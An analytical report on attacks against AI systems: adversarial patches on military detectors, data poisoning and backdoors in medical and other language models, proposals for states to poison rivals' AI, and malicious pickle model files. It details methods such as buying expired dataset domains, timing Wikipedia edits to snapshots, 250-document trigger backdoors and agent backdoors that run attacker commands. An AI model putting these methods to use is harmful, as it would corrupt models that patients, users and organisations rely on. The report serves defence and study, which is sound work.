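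DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had transferred GARD's defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer doesn't show which weapons or intelligence systems use the defences, or how well they work there.

A second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to create a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to assess them. DARPA's rationale is that most attacks on AI have been demonstrated where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model, so the findings "don't necessarily reflect" how attacks would work in military operations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* quotes the project notice, which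 reports no known arrangement for assessing deployed systems in this way.

SABER covers models that classify or detect things, not language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Tampering with the computer environment a model runs in also counts as an attack, so an attack can succeed in a SABER exercise without an adversarial example. The FAQ and programme descriptions set out aims and rules but give no success rates.

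The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has published less on attacks. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a paper by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues for a NATO research meeting, discusses uses of AI such as surveillance, threat evaluation and underwater mine warfare, and includes manipulated inputs among AI's problems. The paper is an overview and does not test a fielded system.

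### Other sensors and human eyes

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that the danger to military systems is smaller than the academic literature suggests, because an enemy usually has simpler ways to hide something and a system that combines several sensors is harder to deceive. Several of the people who ran the desert test also wrote this RAND study, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

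The point about simpler methods is strong, because Lian and colleagues compared their patterns with other optimised patches but not with a hangar or a camouflage net. An air force would want to know whether the patterns work better than those. Hartnett and colleagues argue that any patch attack should be compared with simpler methods, but they did not run the comparison themselves because their patches failed.

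Whether extra sensors help depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a printed pattern hides an aircraft from the camera model 80% of the time, metal reflectors fool the radar model 35% of the time, and the two effects are independent. If the system reports a target when either sensor finds one, the attacker has to fool both, and succeeds 0.80 × 0.35 = 28% of the time. If it reports a target only when both find one, fooling either is enough, and the attacker succeeds 1 − 0.20 × 0.65 = 87% of the time. Designers may choose the second rule to reduce false alarms, but it makes hiding easier.

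Human review has a similar limit. It protects well against false targets, because an analyst who checks each reported target will probably recognise a decoy pattern on the ground. But the model does not report hidden targets, so the analyst would have to search the images in which it found nothing, which is the work it was meant to save. In a December 2025 commentary for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, Shaza Arif adds that putting a person back into the process loses the speed for which armed forces want AI, and that surveillance often involves few people to begin with. She too recommends independent types of sensor.

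### When the enemy has the model

The opposing argument is that secrecy won't last. A drone that comes down in enemy territory may carry its recognition model, and whoever finds it could then attack the model with full knowledge of it, even without access to its training data. An enemy may not even need the drone, because it can attack a military model built on a public one by using the public model's known parameter values. Vasankari (2025) makes this point in *AI and cyber security*, a set of slides by a former Finnish naval officer who works on defence AI. The detectors in the RAND test and in Woo and Lee's test all began as public networks trained on everyday photographs.

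The pattern that Lian and colleagues developed on YOLOv5n hid every aircraft from at least seven other detectors, so replacing a captured model with a retrained one might not stop such an attack. Gajjar and colleagues' copy of their target model was nearly as useful for designing attacks as the original, but they could make it only because they could observe the target's inputs and outputs.

But a copy of the model removes only one obstacle. The RAND team owned the models it attacked and still failed in every frame. A captured drone would also give an enemy the camera. The enemy could then photograph test patches from the right height in the right light and keep changing them until they worked, which the RAND team did not do. The danger is therefore greatest for systems that an enemy can capture whole and that always fly at similar heights, and smaller for a satellite whose sensor and software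 stay out of reach.

### What stays classified

None of the attacks described here targeted a military system in use. The researchers used public detectors as stand-ins, and outsiders cannot check how closely these resemble fielded systems. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's thesis on AI in intelligence work, notes that much of the relevant data is classified for national security reasons. It also cites a complaint that scholars write disproportionately about autonomous weapons, when armed forces more often use AI to process intelligence.

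An armed force that found a serious weakness in its own recognition software would have strong reason to conceal it, and one that found a weakness in a rival's would keep quiet so that the rival did not repair it. Failed attacks would also stay secret, since an enemy would learn from the reports what not to try. The lack of a publicly confirmed attack on a military recognition model is therefore weak evidence that such models are safe. It is equally weak evidence that such attacks are already common but classified, because outsiders cannot test that claim.

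## Health care and language models: how little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who poisons training data can act months before the model is in use, from anywhere, without knowing who will use it. A printed patch or a false radio signal works only if it reaches the target's sensors while the model is running. Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers train them largely on text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

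The most direct test of such an attack comes from health care. A language model that gives wrong advice about a drug or a vaccine could harm a patient even if every machine in the hospital works properly.

Developers first pretrain these models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a collection of billions or trillions of tokens. They then fine-tune the models on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach them to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Most of the attacks below target pretraining, where developers have the least control over the text.

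### Two thousand false articles

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a peer-reviewed paper in Nature Medicine, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. They replaced some of the original text with AI-generated false medical articles and trained language models on the result. The attacker in this scenario needs no access to the model and no knowledge of how it works.

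At the lowest dose, vaccine misinformation replaced 0.001% of the training tokens. This was one million tokens out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate, according to figures from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

Models trained on clean data also make harmful mistakes, so the poisoning added to an existing problem. The researchers simulated the attack on only one dataset, so the result needs repeating on others.

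Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, which reposts a news report, says that over 7% of answers were harmful when 0.001% of the data was poisoned, and over 10% when 0.01% was. These figures include mistakes a clean model might also have made, so they are not comparable with the 4.8% increase. They suggest that ten times as much poison caused much less than ten times as much harm.

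The attack was further from real use than some accounts suggest. The researchers trained their own models and did not alter GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone, their own institution, says they injected misinformation into popular models such as these. They measured what their models wrote and did not test how doctors or patients would act after reading it.

### Why the exams missed it

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models, probably because most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice exams covering a wide range of medicine. If an exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the poison makes the model get three more of those ten wrong, its score falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Multiple-choice exams also don't test the answers a model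 writes in its own words, which are what a patient would read.

A hospital that chose a model by its exam results would therefore have no warning. The same would be true if someone had tampered with the finished model instead of its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, a 2024 paper in npj Digital Medicine, describes how changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, planted false medical facts without weakening its performance on other biomedical tasks. Unlike the attack Alber and colleagues describe, which only requires getting text into the training data, this one requires access to the model.

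### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Alber and colleagues put the false articles into the dataset themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023; published by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024) describes two ways an outsider could do it.

The attack that is easier to verify exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. The publisher checks what is at each address once, but anyone who uses the dataset later has to download the content again. In the meantime some domain names expire, and an attacker can buy them and put something else at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each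 of ten datasets, though an updated table gives somewhat lower figures.

The researchers bought several expired domains from each of these datasets and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified their chosen image 60% of the time.

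These figures are mostly about images. Large text collections usually come as stored copies, so buying a domain after a copy is made does not change that copy, although the new owner could publish poisoned text there before the next one is made.

The other method, which suits text better, uses Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve any vandalism present when a page is copied, even though editors usually remove it from the live page quickly. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues studied came more than an hour after the edit. From the timing of copying and reversions, they estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot.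 For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

They made no edits to test this, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. Wikipedia is also a small part of most training data. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training collection, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the collection. That is still four times the share that Alber and colleagues replaced, although they measured tokens rather than documents. Companies rarely disclose how much of their training text outsiders can edit.

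Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets and found no signs that someone had bought domains to poison them. They also proposed defences. A publisher can accompany each address with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the content changes. Six of the datasets have since adopted this, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot while editors check it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

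### Counting documents instead of percentages

Alber and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, expressed the dose as a percentage of the training data, so by that measure a larger training set needs more poison. They estimated that a similar attack on Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Both figures are 20 times those in their own experiment.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack can stay the same even as models get larger. Their preprint, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count measures a model's size. For each size they used about 20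 tokens of text per parameter, and for the two smallest they also tried half and double that amount.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

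The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share is this total divided by the size of each training set. The last column shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the set, the share an earlier study of pretraining assumed.

| Model | Training tokens | Share filled by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
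|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The attack worked equally well on the largest and smallest training sets, although the poisoned share was more than 40 times smaller in the largest. If 250 documents are enough, adding clean text does not protect the model, and a larger collection gives the attacker more places to put them. Developers could expect the largest model to be the safest if an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, because few attackers could place the 155,000 documents required.

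Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning more from each example. Another likely reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so the model never learns from that text to respond to the trigger normally.

The pattern also held in smaller tests. When the researchers trained an existing model further to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

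Two preprints from 2026 support the pattern but not the number. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a model use software tools in a hidden, unwanted way. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, five poisoned examples were enough for a different backdoor to work 96% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 25% in one with 1.5 billion, though the smaller model's figure comes from a single run. The number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and the type of training. Both preprints tested fine-tuning, so they do not replicate Souly and colleagues' main result, which is about pretraining.

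### Does the rule apply to medical falsehoods?

If it does, Alber and colleagues' 2,000 articles might be enough for LLaMA 2 as well, and their estimate of 40,000 would be far too high. But a larger collection of text also contains more true statements about vaccines, which might dilute the false ones. They can't dilute a secret trigger in the same way, because clean text never contradicts it.

A preprint by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, gives some indirect evidence. The researchers planted claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, without using a trigger. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the first company than to the same statement with the names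 swapped.

They set the doses as percentages, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens is easy to work out. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% poison was trained on about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The larger model's poisoned share was a tenth of the smaller model's, but the number of poisoned tokens and the effect were about the same.

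This suggests the absolute amount may matter for opinions too. However, Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this, and other pairs of models in their results match less closely. A preference between two companies is also easier to shift than a medical fact that thousands of documents state correctly.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When they trained the language-switching model further on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, and how fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

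Graf and colleagues did fine-tune their models, on clean conversations and safety examples. With 0.1% poisoned data, this reduced the smallest model's bias from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points and the largest model's from 19.0 to 2.6. If fine-tuning works the same way on false medical beliefs, it would remove much of the damage Alber and colleagues found, especially in larger models.

Backdoors with triggers can last longer. In the October 2026 preprint *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more complex backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, which took about 500,000 documents, and then put the models through three stages of clean training. They counted a prompt as a successful attack if the agent produced the command at least once in 32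 tries.

In a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in the user's work, but on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Success rose with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues saw after fine-tuning. The difference may again come from the trigger, because training on ordinary conversations can correct a general bias, but those conversations do not contain the trigger and so do not train the model to stop responding to it.

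Hu and colleagues also show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Making a model write gibberish takes much less poisoned data than making it carry out a particular action after realistic training.

### What filters let through

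Developers discard most of the data they collect from the web. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned data would remain if an attacker posted it in the comments under web pages. They used stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on live sites.

Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and the quality and language filters then let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

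That makes the filters look stronger than they are, because most of the reduction comes from pages without comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, about 6,300 would be enough, assuming every post was accepted. The filters also apply to a page as a whole, and replacing its real comments with poisoned ones made no significant difference to its chance of getting through.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite the collected text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. In health care, false claims are the more serious problem because a fluent falsehood about a vaccine may go unnoticed, whereas gibberish is obvious to anyone using the model.

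Triggers can be just as inconspicuous. The preprint *SCOUT* (2025) describes three backdoors triggered by ordinary medical vocabulary. Defences that look for odd wording miss them, because words like "fever" are normal in a clinical note. *SCOUT* proposes a defence that instead measures how strongly each word pushes the model towards a particular output, and reports that it detects both these backdoors and more conspicuous ones.

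A hospital that downloads a finished model has a harder task, because it usually cannot see the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), also a preprint, provides deliberately poisoned models for testing ways to find a trigger without the training data or a clean model for comparison.

### Checking the answers

Alber and colleagues' defence needs no access to the training data or the model's internals. It checks what the model writes against a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. If an answer recommends a drug for a disease and the graph does not link the two, the defence flags it.

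The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 harmful passages, it would catch about 92 and raise about 23 false alarms.

The check can be no more reliable than the graph. It would flag a correct recommendation based on research too recent to be in the graph, and it would probably miss an answer that was harmful because it left out a warning.

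A larger share of the warnings would also be false if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where five passages in 100 were harmful, it would catch four or five of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so more than 80% of its warnings would be wrong.

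## Defence: the case that states could poison each other's AI systems

Like the developer of a medical chatbot, an army that trains its models on public data or builds on public models cannot check everything its AI has learned from. Some military writers see this as a danger to their own side, and others as an opportunity to weaken an enemy before a war.

### The argument in its holders' terms

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urges the United States to poison the training data of rivals such as China and Russia in peacetime, so that their drones might misidentify American vehicles in a later war. The article was published in June 2025 on Articles of War, a website of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point.

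Conti would treat poisoning a rival state's AI as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. The surest route would be through a compromised engineer on the rival's staff, although Conti calls this the hardest and riskiest option. The poison could be a backdoor or small distortions that build up over time. Conti expects rivals to screen their data and to retaliate, and considers the United States especially vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

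*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers poisoning from the defender's side and calls it "a major strategic vulnerability". Armies, ministries and companies build on the same public datasets and models, so an attacker who corrupts one of them could affect many systems without breaking into a classified network. The trigger for a failure might be a pattern on vehicles or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in war. Hershkovitz believes poisoning weakens deterrence, because a government cannot threaten to punish an attack it has not noticed.

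### Five steps that all have to work

Suppose a state wants an enemy's drones to mistake its army trucks for civilian ones. The table lists the steps it would have to take and the closest public evidence for each.

| Step | In the truck example | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the data or a supplier | Find an image collection, labelling firm or base model that the drone's developers use | Reports that armed forces rely on outsiders; tests on civilian web data |
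| Insert the poison | Add pictures of army trucks that carry a chosen pattern and the label "civilian" | One small experiment with images of military vehicles |
| Survive cleaning and retraining | Get past data checks, acceptance tests and later updates | Civilian experiments; one test of a screening tool on military images |
| Trigger it in the field | Paint the pattern on real trucks so that a drone's camera can see it | Field tests of patches against models that nobody had poisoned |
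| Gain a military effect | Have the drones spare a convoy when it matters | Legal and strategic argument only |

The plan fails if any of its five steps fails. Nobody has published real odds for these steps, so the figures here are invented. If each step had a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones had worked, the whole plan would succeed about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At those odds, a state that made ten independent attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one success, but it might not know which had worked until it used the trigger. Ten attempts through the same supplier would not be independent, because one clean-up could end them all.

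### Getting at the data

The evidence is strongest for the first step. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Kwik (2024) explains that developers can find many labelled pictures of dogs but few of infantry fighting vehicles, so they take shortcuts such as using open datasets, paying outsiders to label images or adapting someone else's model. The Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones. In *AutoDetect*, a preprint from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write that it is sometimes impossible to develop military detectors without open data or pre-trained models.

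An attacker would still need to learn which dataset or labelling firm a weapon depends on. The experiments with expired web domains and Wikipedia snapshots showed how an outsider could alter public datasets, but did not show whether any army trains its AI on them.

The shortage of military images also supports the objection that an army's data would be hard to poison. An army may photograph the vehicles itself and keep the pictures on a closed network, where a small collection is easy to inspect. At five seconds per image, one person could check 2,000 images in under three hours, while a million would take about 35 working weeks. Hershkovitz answers that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, so the poison could be in the model before the army adds its own data, though it would then have to survive the fine-tuning.

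### A test with military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues ran the most direct public test of the second step. They had too few military images, so they assembled a small dataset, MilCivVeh. They then adapted an existing attack, BadDet, which adds a conspicuous patch to training images so that the trained detector makes errors when the patch appears. The attack could succeed, but only when they poisoned "a substantial portion" of the data, so they doubted its practical value.

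The attack uses a patch because an enemy is unlikely to get inside a well-guarded camera system to alter its images, but could attach a printed pattern to a tank. People can easily spot such patches, so the attack relies on nobody checking the training images one by one. That is plausible for a huge public collection, but much less so for a small one, where an attacker could more easily poison a large share of the images.

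Commentators more often cite the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size tested. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* uses it to argue that contaminating a rival's training data would be cheap sabotage. The backdoor in that experiment made models write gibberish, and the experiment did not measure the cost of getting documents into a rival's training set.

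It also doesn't contradict the Dutch result, because one is a number of poisoned samples and the other is a share of the dataset. In a set of 1,000 images, 250 would be 25%, while in a set of a million they would be 0.025%. Neither study establishes how many poisoned images an attacker would need against a large military detector. *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's paper from the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, also tested poisoning, but on simulated data.

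### Getting past the checks

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a preprint on civilian vehicles, describes a known trade-off in which stronger poison is easier to detect. Developers can also clean their data before training. Liezenga and colleagues found that existing screening methods did poorly on their images, so they built an autoencoder that outperformed those methods and can learn from non-military images. But they designed it to find patches, so it may miss subtler changes.

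The finished model then has to pass acceptance tests. US policy requires three senior officials to verify seven criteria, covering human judgement and reliability, before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, according to *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Emily Bobenrieth's account of an expert panel. Liezenga and colleagues expect extensive testing to expose a detector that fails on a whole class of objects.

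Testing is much less likely to catch a backdoor, because testers would have to show the detector the pattern that triggers it by chance. Later training might still remove the backdoor without anyone finding it. In the language-model experiments, some backdoors lasted through several rounds of clean training while others faded. An army would retrain its detectors as the enemy's equipment changed, but the public experiments do not test a military detector over years of such updates.

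### From a painted pattern to an advantage in battle

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), a preprint on civilian detectors, criticises earlier work for ignoring the physical conditions that change how a trigger looks. RAND's desert test, in which printed patches failed in every frame, shows how much distance and scale can matter. A backdoor might work better under such conditions, because the attacker trains the model to respond to a chosen trigger, which can be a large, plain shape instead of a detailed pattern. But a plain shape is more likely to appear by chance, perhaps during testing.

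Hershkovitz uses the well-known example of stickers on a stop sign to illustrate how a trigger activates poison. Those stickers were an evasion attack on an unpoisoned model, so they are not evidence that a planted trigger would work in the field.

Even a working trigger may not bring a military advantage. Kwik notes that a poisoner generally cannot know when, where or how the enemy will use the system. A backdoor gives the attacker more control over the effects than poisoning that lowers accuracy in general, but it is harder to create. Conti writes only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood" of misidentification, and suggests combining data corruption with camouflage and decoys.

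Both writers think the attacker could also benefit if the enemy lost faith in its AI and fell back on slower human decisions. This fits poorly with the plan for a hidden backdoor, because the enemy would have no reason to lose faith until it saw errors, and then it could look for the cause and retrain the model. Visible errors could still help the attacker in the middle of a battle, when the enemy had no time to retrain.

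Poisoned data may also spread beyond its target. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White warns that civilian and military developers share and reuse data, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system could end up in civilian infrastructure or humanitarian systems and be impossible to remove fully. It could also reach the attacker's own forces if they draw on the same public sources. A secret trigger would reduce that risk until others discovered it.

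### What the scholarly literature adds

Much of the scholarship is about whether poisoning would be lawful rather than whether it would work. In his article, Kwik proposes that poisoning should count as an attack under the law of war if the poisoner can foresee violent results. General poisoning would seldom meet that test because too much time passes before the system is used, while a backdoor would meet it more easily. The article contains no new experiments, and its evidence that backdoors work comes from civilian research, such as a digit-reading program that output "8" whenever one pixel in the corner changed. In a later post, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, Kwik writes that the consequences of such attacks are "less known" for military systems than for civilian ones.

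*“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, considers operations against the data China uses to develop AI. In a summary in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Corn and Jensen conclude that poisoning this data would probably not amount to a use of force, but could be an unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters that are its own to decide. They say they are not advocating such operations and note that there is little state practice to draw on.

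White sees a gap in the law because the rules of armed conflict apply only once fighting starts, after the poisoning has been done. If these lawyers are right, the law would do little to prevent poisoning in peacetime. That would make an attempt more likely but wouldn't affect whether it succeeded.

Technical work on poisoning military AI is scarcer. Liezenga and colleagues say that research on poisoning object detectors is limited and that they need large, representative military datasets to assess the risk properly. Armed forces are unlikely to publish such datasets.

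### Easier sabotage, and the reply

A state that can reach a rival's training data may also be able to steal the finished model, which would be more useful than poisoning the data. The engineer whom Conti hopes to recruit could copy the model, and the state could then test camouflage against it. If the engineer poisoned the data instead, the state would have to wait and hope that the attack worked.

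Other forms of sabotage are more direct. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disrupt its projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Their argument concerns the largest AI projects, not smaller systems such as a drone's detector. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes poisoning training data as a possible method, but as a question for research. It adds that destroying a data centre would be a dramatic escalation, which is one reason a government might prefer a quieter method. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear US strategy to deter sabotage of AI a significant gap.

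The best reply to the objection is that the effects of poisoning can outlast the attacker's access. A spy may lose a post and a stolen model goes out of date, but a backdoor in a widely used base model could pass into new systems for years. States have also been willing to wait for sabotage to take effect. Corn and Jensen cite the Farewell Dossier of the early 1980s, in which, by their account, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that led to a pipeline disaster. That case concerns ordinary software, whose effects engineers can predict and test far better than those of poisoned data.

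### No confirmed military case

There is no publicly confirmed case of one state poisoning another's military AI, but some writers suggest that it is already happening. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2024) says that adversaries "likely already are" working to exploit military AI, including its datasets, but gives no example. In *AI Hacking*, on the site of a US defence information centre, Kurtz (2025) describes the threat without data and refers mostly to national strategies.

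Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* presents a proposal as fact. Its text closely follows Conti's article, which recommends such operations but does not report any.

Hershkovitz's memorandum has a similar problem with its sources. It cites Conti to support three of its four paragraphs on military systems, although Conti presents no data. One of those paragraphs also cites RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, which plays down the danger. Elsewhere Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other go-betweens working for states, but the passage names no incident, and its footnote lists technical papers, surveys and a law article.

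The memorandum presents four "real-world" cases, none of them military. Two are research demonstrations, one on web datasets and one on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating their racist remarks within 16 hours.

The fourth, the Russian-linked Pravda network, comes closest to poisoning by a state. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to its websites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says this has poisoned the training data of chatbots such as ChatGPT, citing their failure to warn users about the network's content. But a chatbot can also find a false claim by searching the web while it answers, so its answers alone don't show that the claim was in its training data.

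## Models from outside suppliers: tampering, inherited faults and dependence

An attacker who cannot reach an organisation's training data may still supply its model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often download a pre-trained one from a public website or pay to use one that runs on a supplier's computers. Both practices create what officials and researchers call supply-chain risk, a term that covers three problems.

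Suppose a pumping station gets its anomaly detector from an outside supplier. The downloaded file might contain harmful code that takes over an engineer's computer, even if the detector works perfectly. A file without harmful code might still have a backdoor in its learned weights that makes the detector ignore one kind of sabotage. If the detector is an online service, the supplier might withdraw or change it when the station has no replacement.

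Harmful code has turned up in real files on public sites. In 2026, the US Department of Defense began removing a supplier's model it had been using. The public evidence that backdoors pass from one model to another comes from experiments.

### Why opening a model can run a program

Developers share a model by saving it to a file, and many use pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, preprint) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model. Some instructions fetch a function by name, and others call it with arguments also stored in the file.

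A harmless model file might call a function that reads the model's weights. But Python can also call functions that run commands on the computer, so an attacker can put such a call in the file, and the command will run while the model is loading.

Files made with Keras, another machine-learning tool, share pickle's weakness because they can include a "Lambda layer", which stores a developer's own code as one step of the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, rated 15 formats and found pickle and its close relatives the most dangerous. They considered Safetensors safe because it stores only numbers.

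### Ninety-one malicious models

In a study presented at the 2024 International Conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), Zhao and colleagues ran a scanner for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The financial technology company Ant Group keeps this copy for its own use. The scanner extracts code from each file without running it and traces what the code would do, such as collect passwords and send them to another computer.

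Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 they checked, or about one in 7,800. Seventy-six of the malicious models used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Lambda layers. They also checked 176,386 datasets, of which 6,578 came with a loading script. This is a small program that ran by default when someone opened the dataset. Nine of the scripts were malicious, or about one in 730.

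Some of the malicious models opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. One account had uploaded ten of these, labelled "for research use" with a warning not to download them, but the connections worked. One of the malicious dataset scripts stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent out a list of the programs running on the computer.

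The totals overstate the number of real attacks, because some of the flagged code was researchers' harmless demonstrations. The study also counts uploads rather than victims. None of the cases it describes in detail targeted a utility, hospital or armed force, although a stolen password or remote connection would be just as useful to an intruder there. This kind of attack is closer to ordinary malware than to evasion or poisoning, because it can succeed without changing the model's outputs.

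### Scanners, safe loaders and safer formats

Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they can flag harmless code and miss malicious models. In Zhao and colleagues' scan, a single function with many legitimate uses accounted for 91% of the 4,639 suspicious items, and none of these uses was malicious. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

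A safe loader allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main software for building such models, made one its default in November 2024. But Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular model collections that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would refuse to open. Some software libraries switch the loader off so that their models will work.

PickleBall, the alternative that Kellas and colleagues propose, analyses each library's code and creates a separate approved list for it. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An operator using it would therefore have to do without about one in five legitimate models or check them another way.

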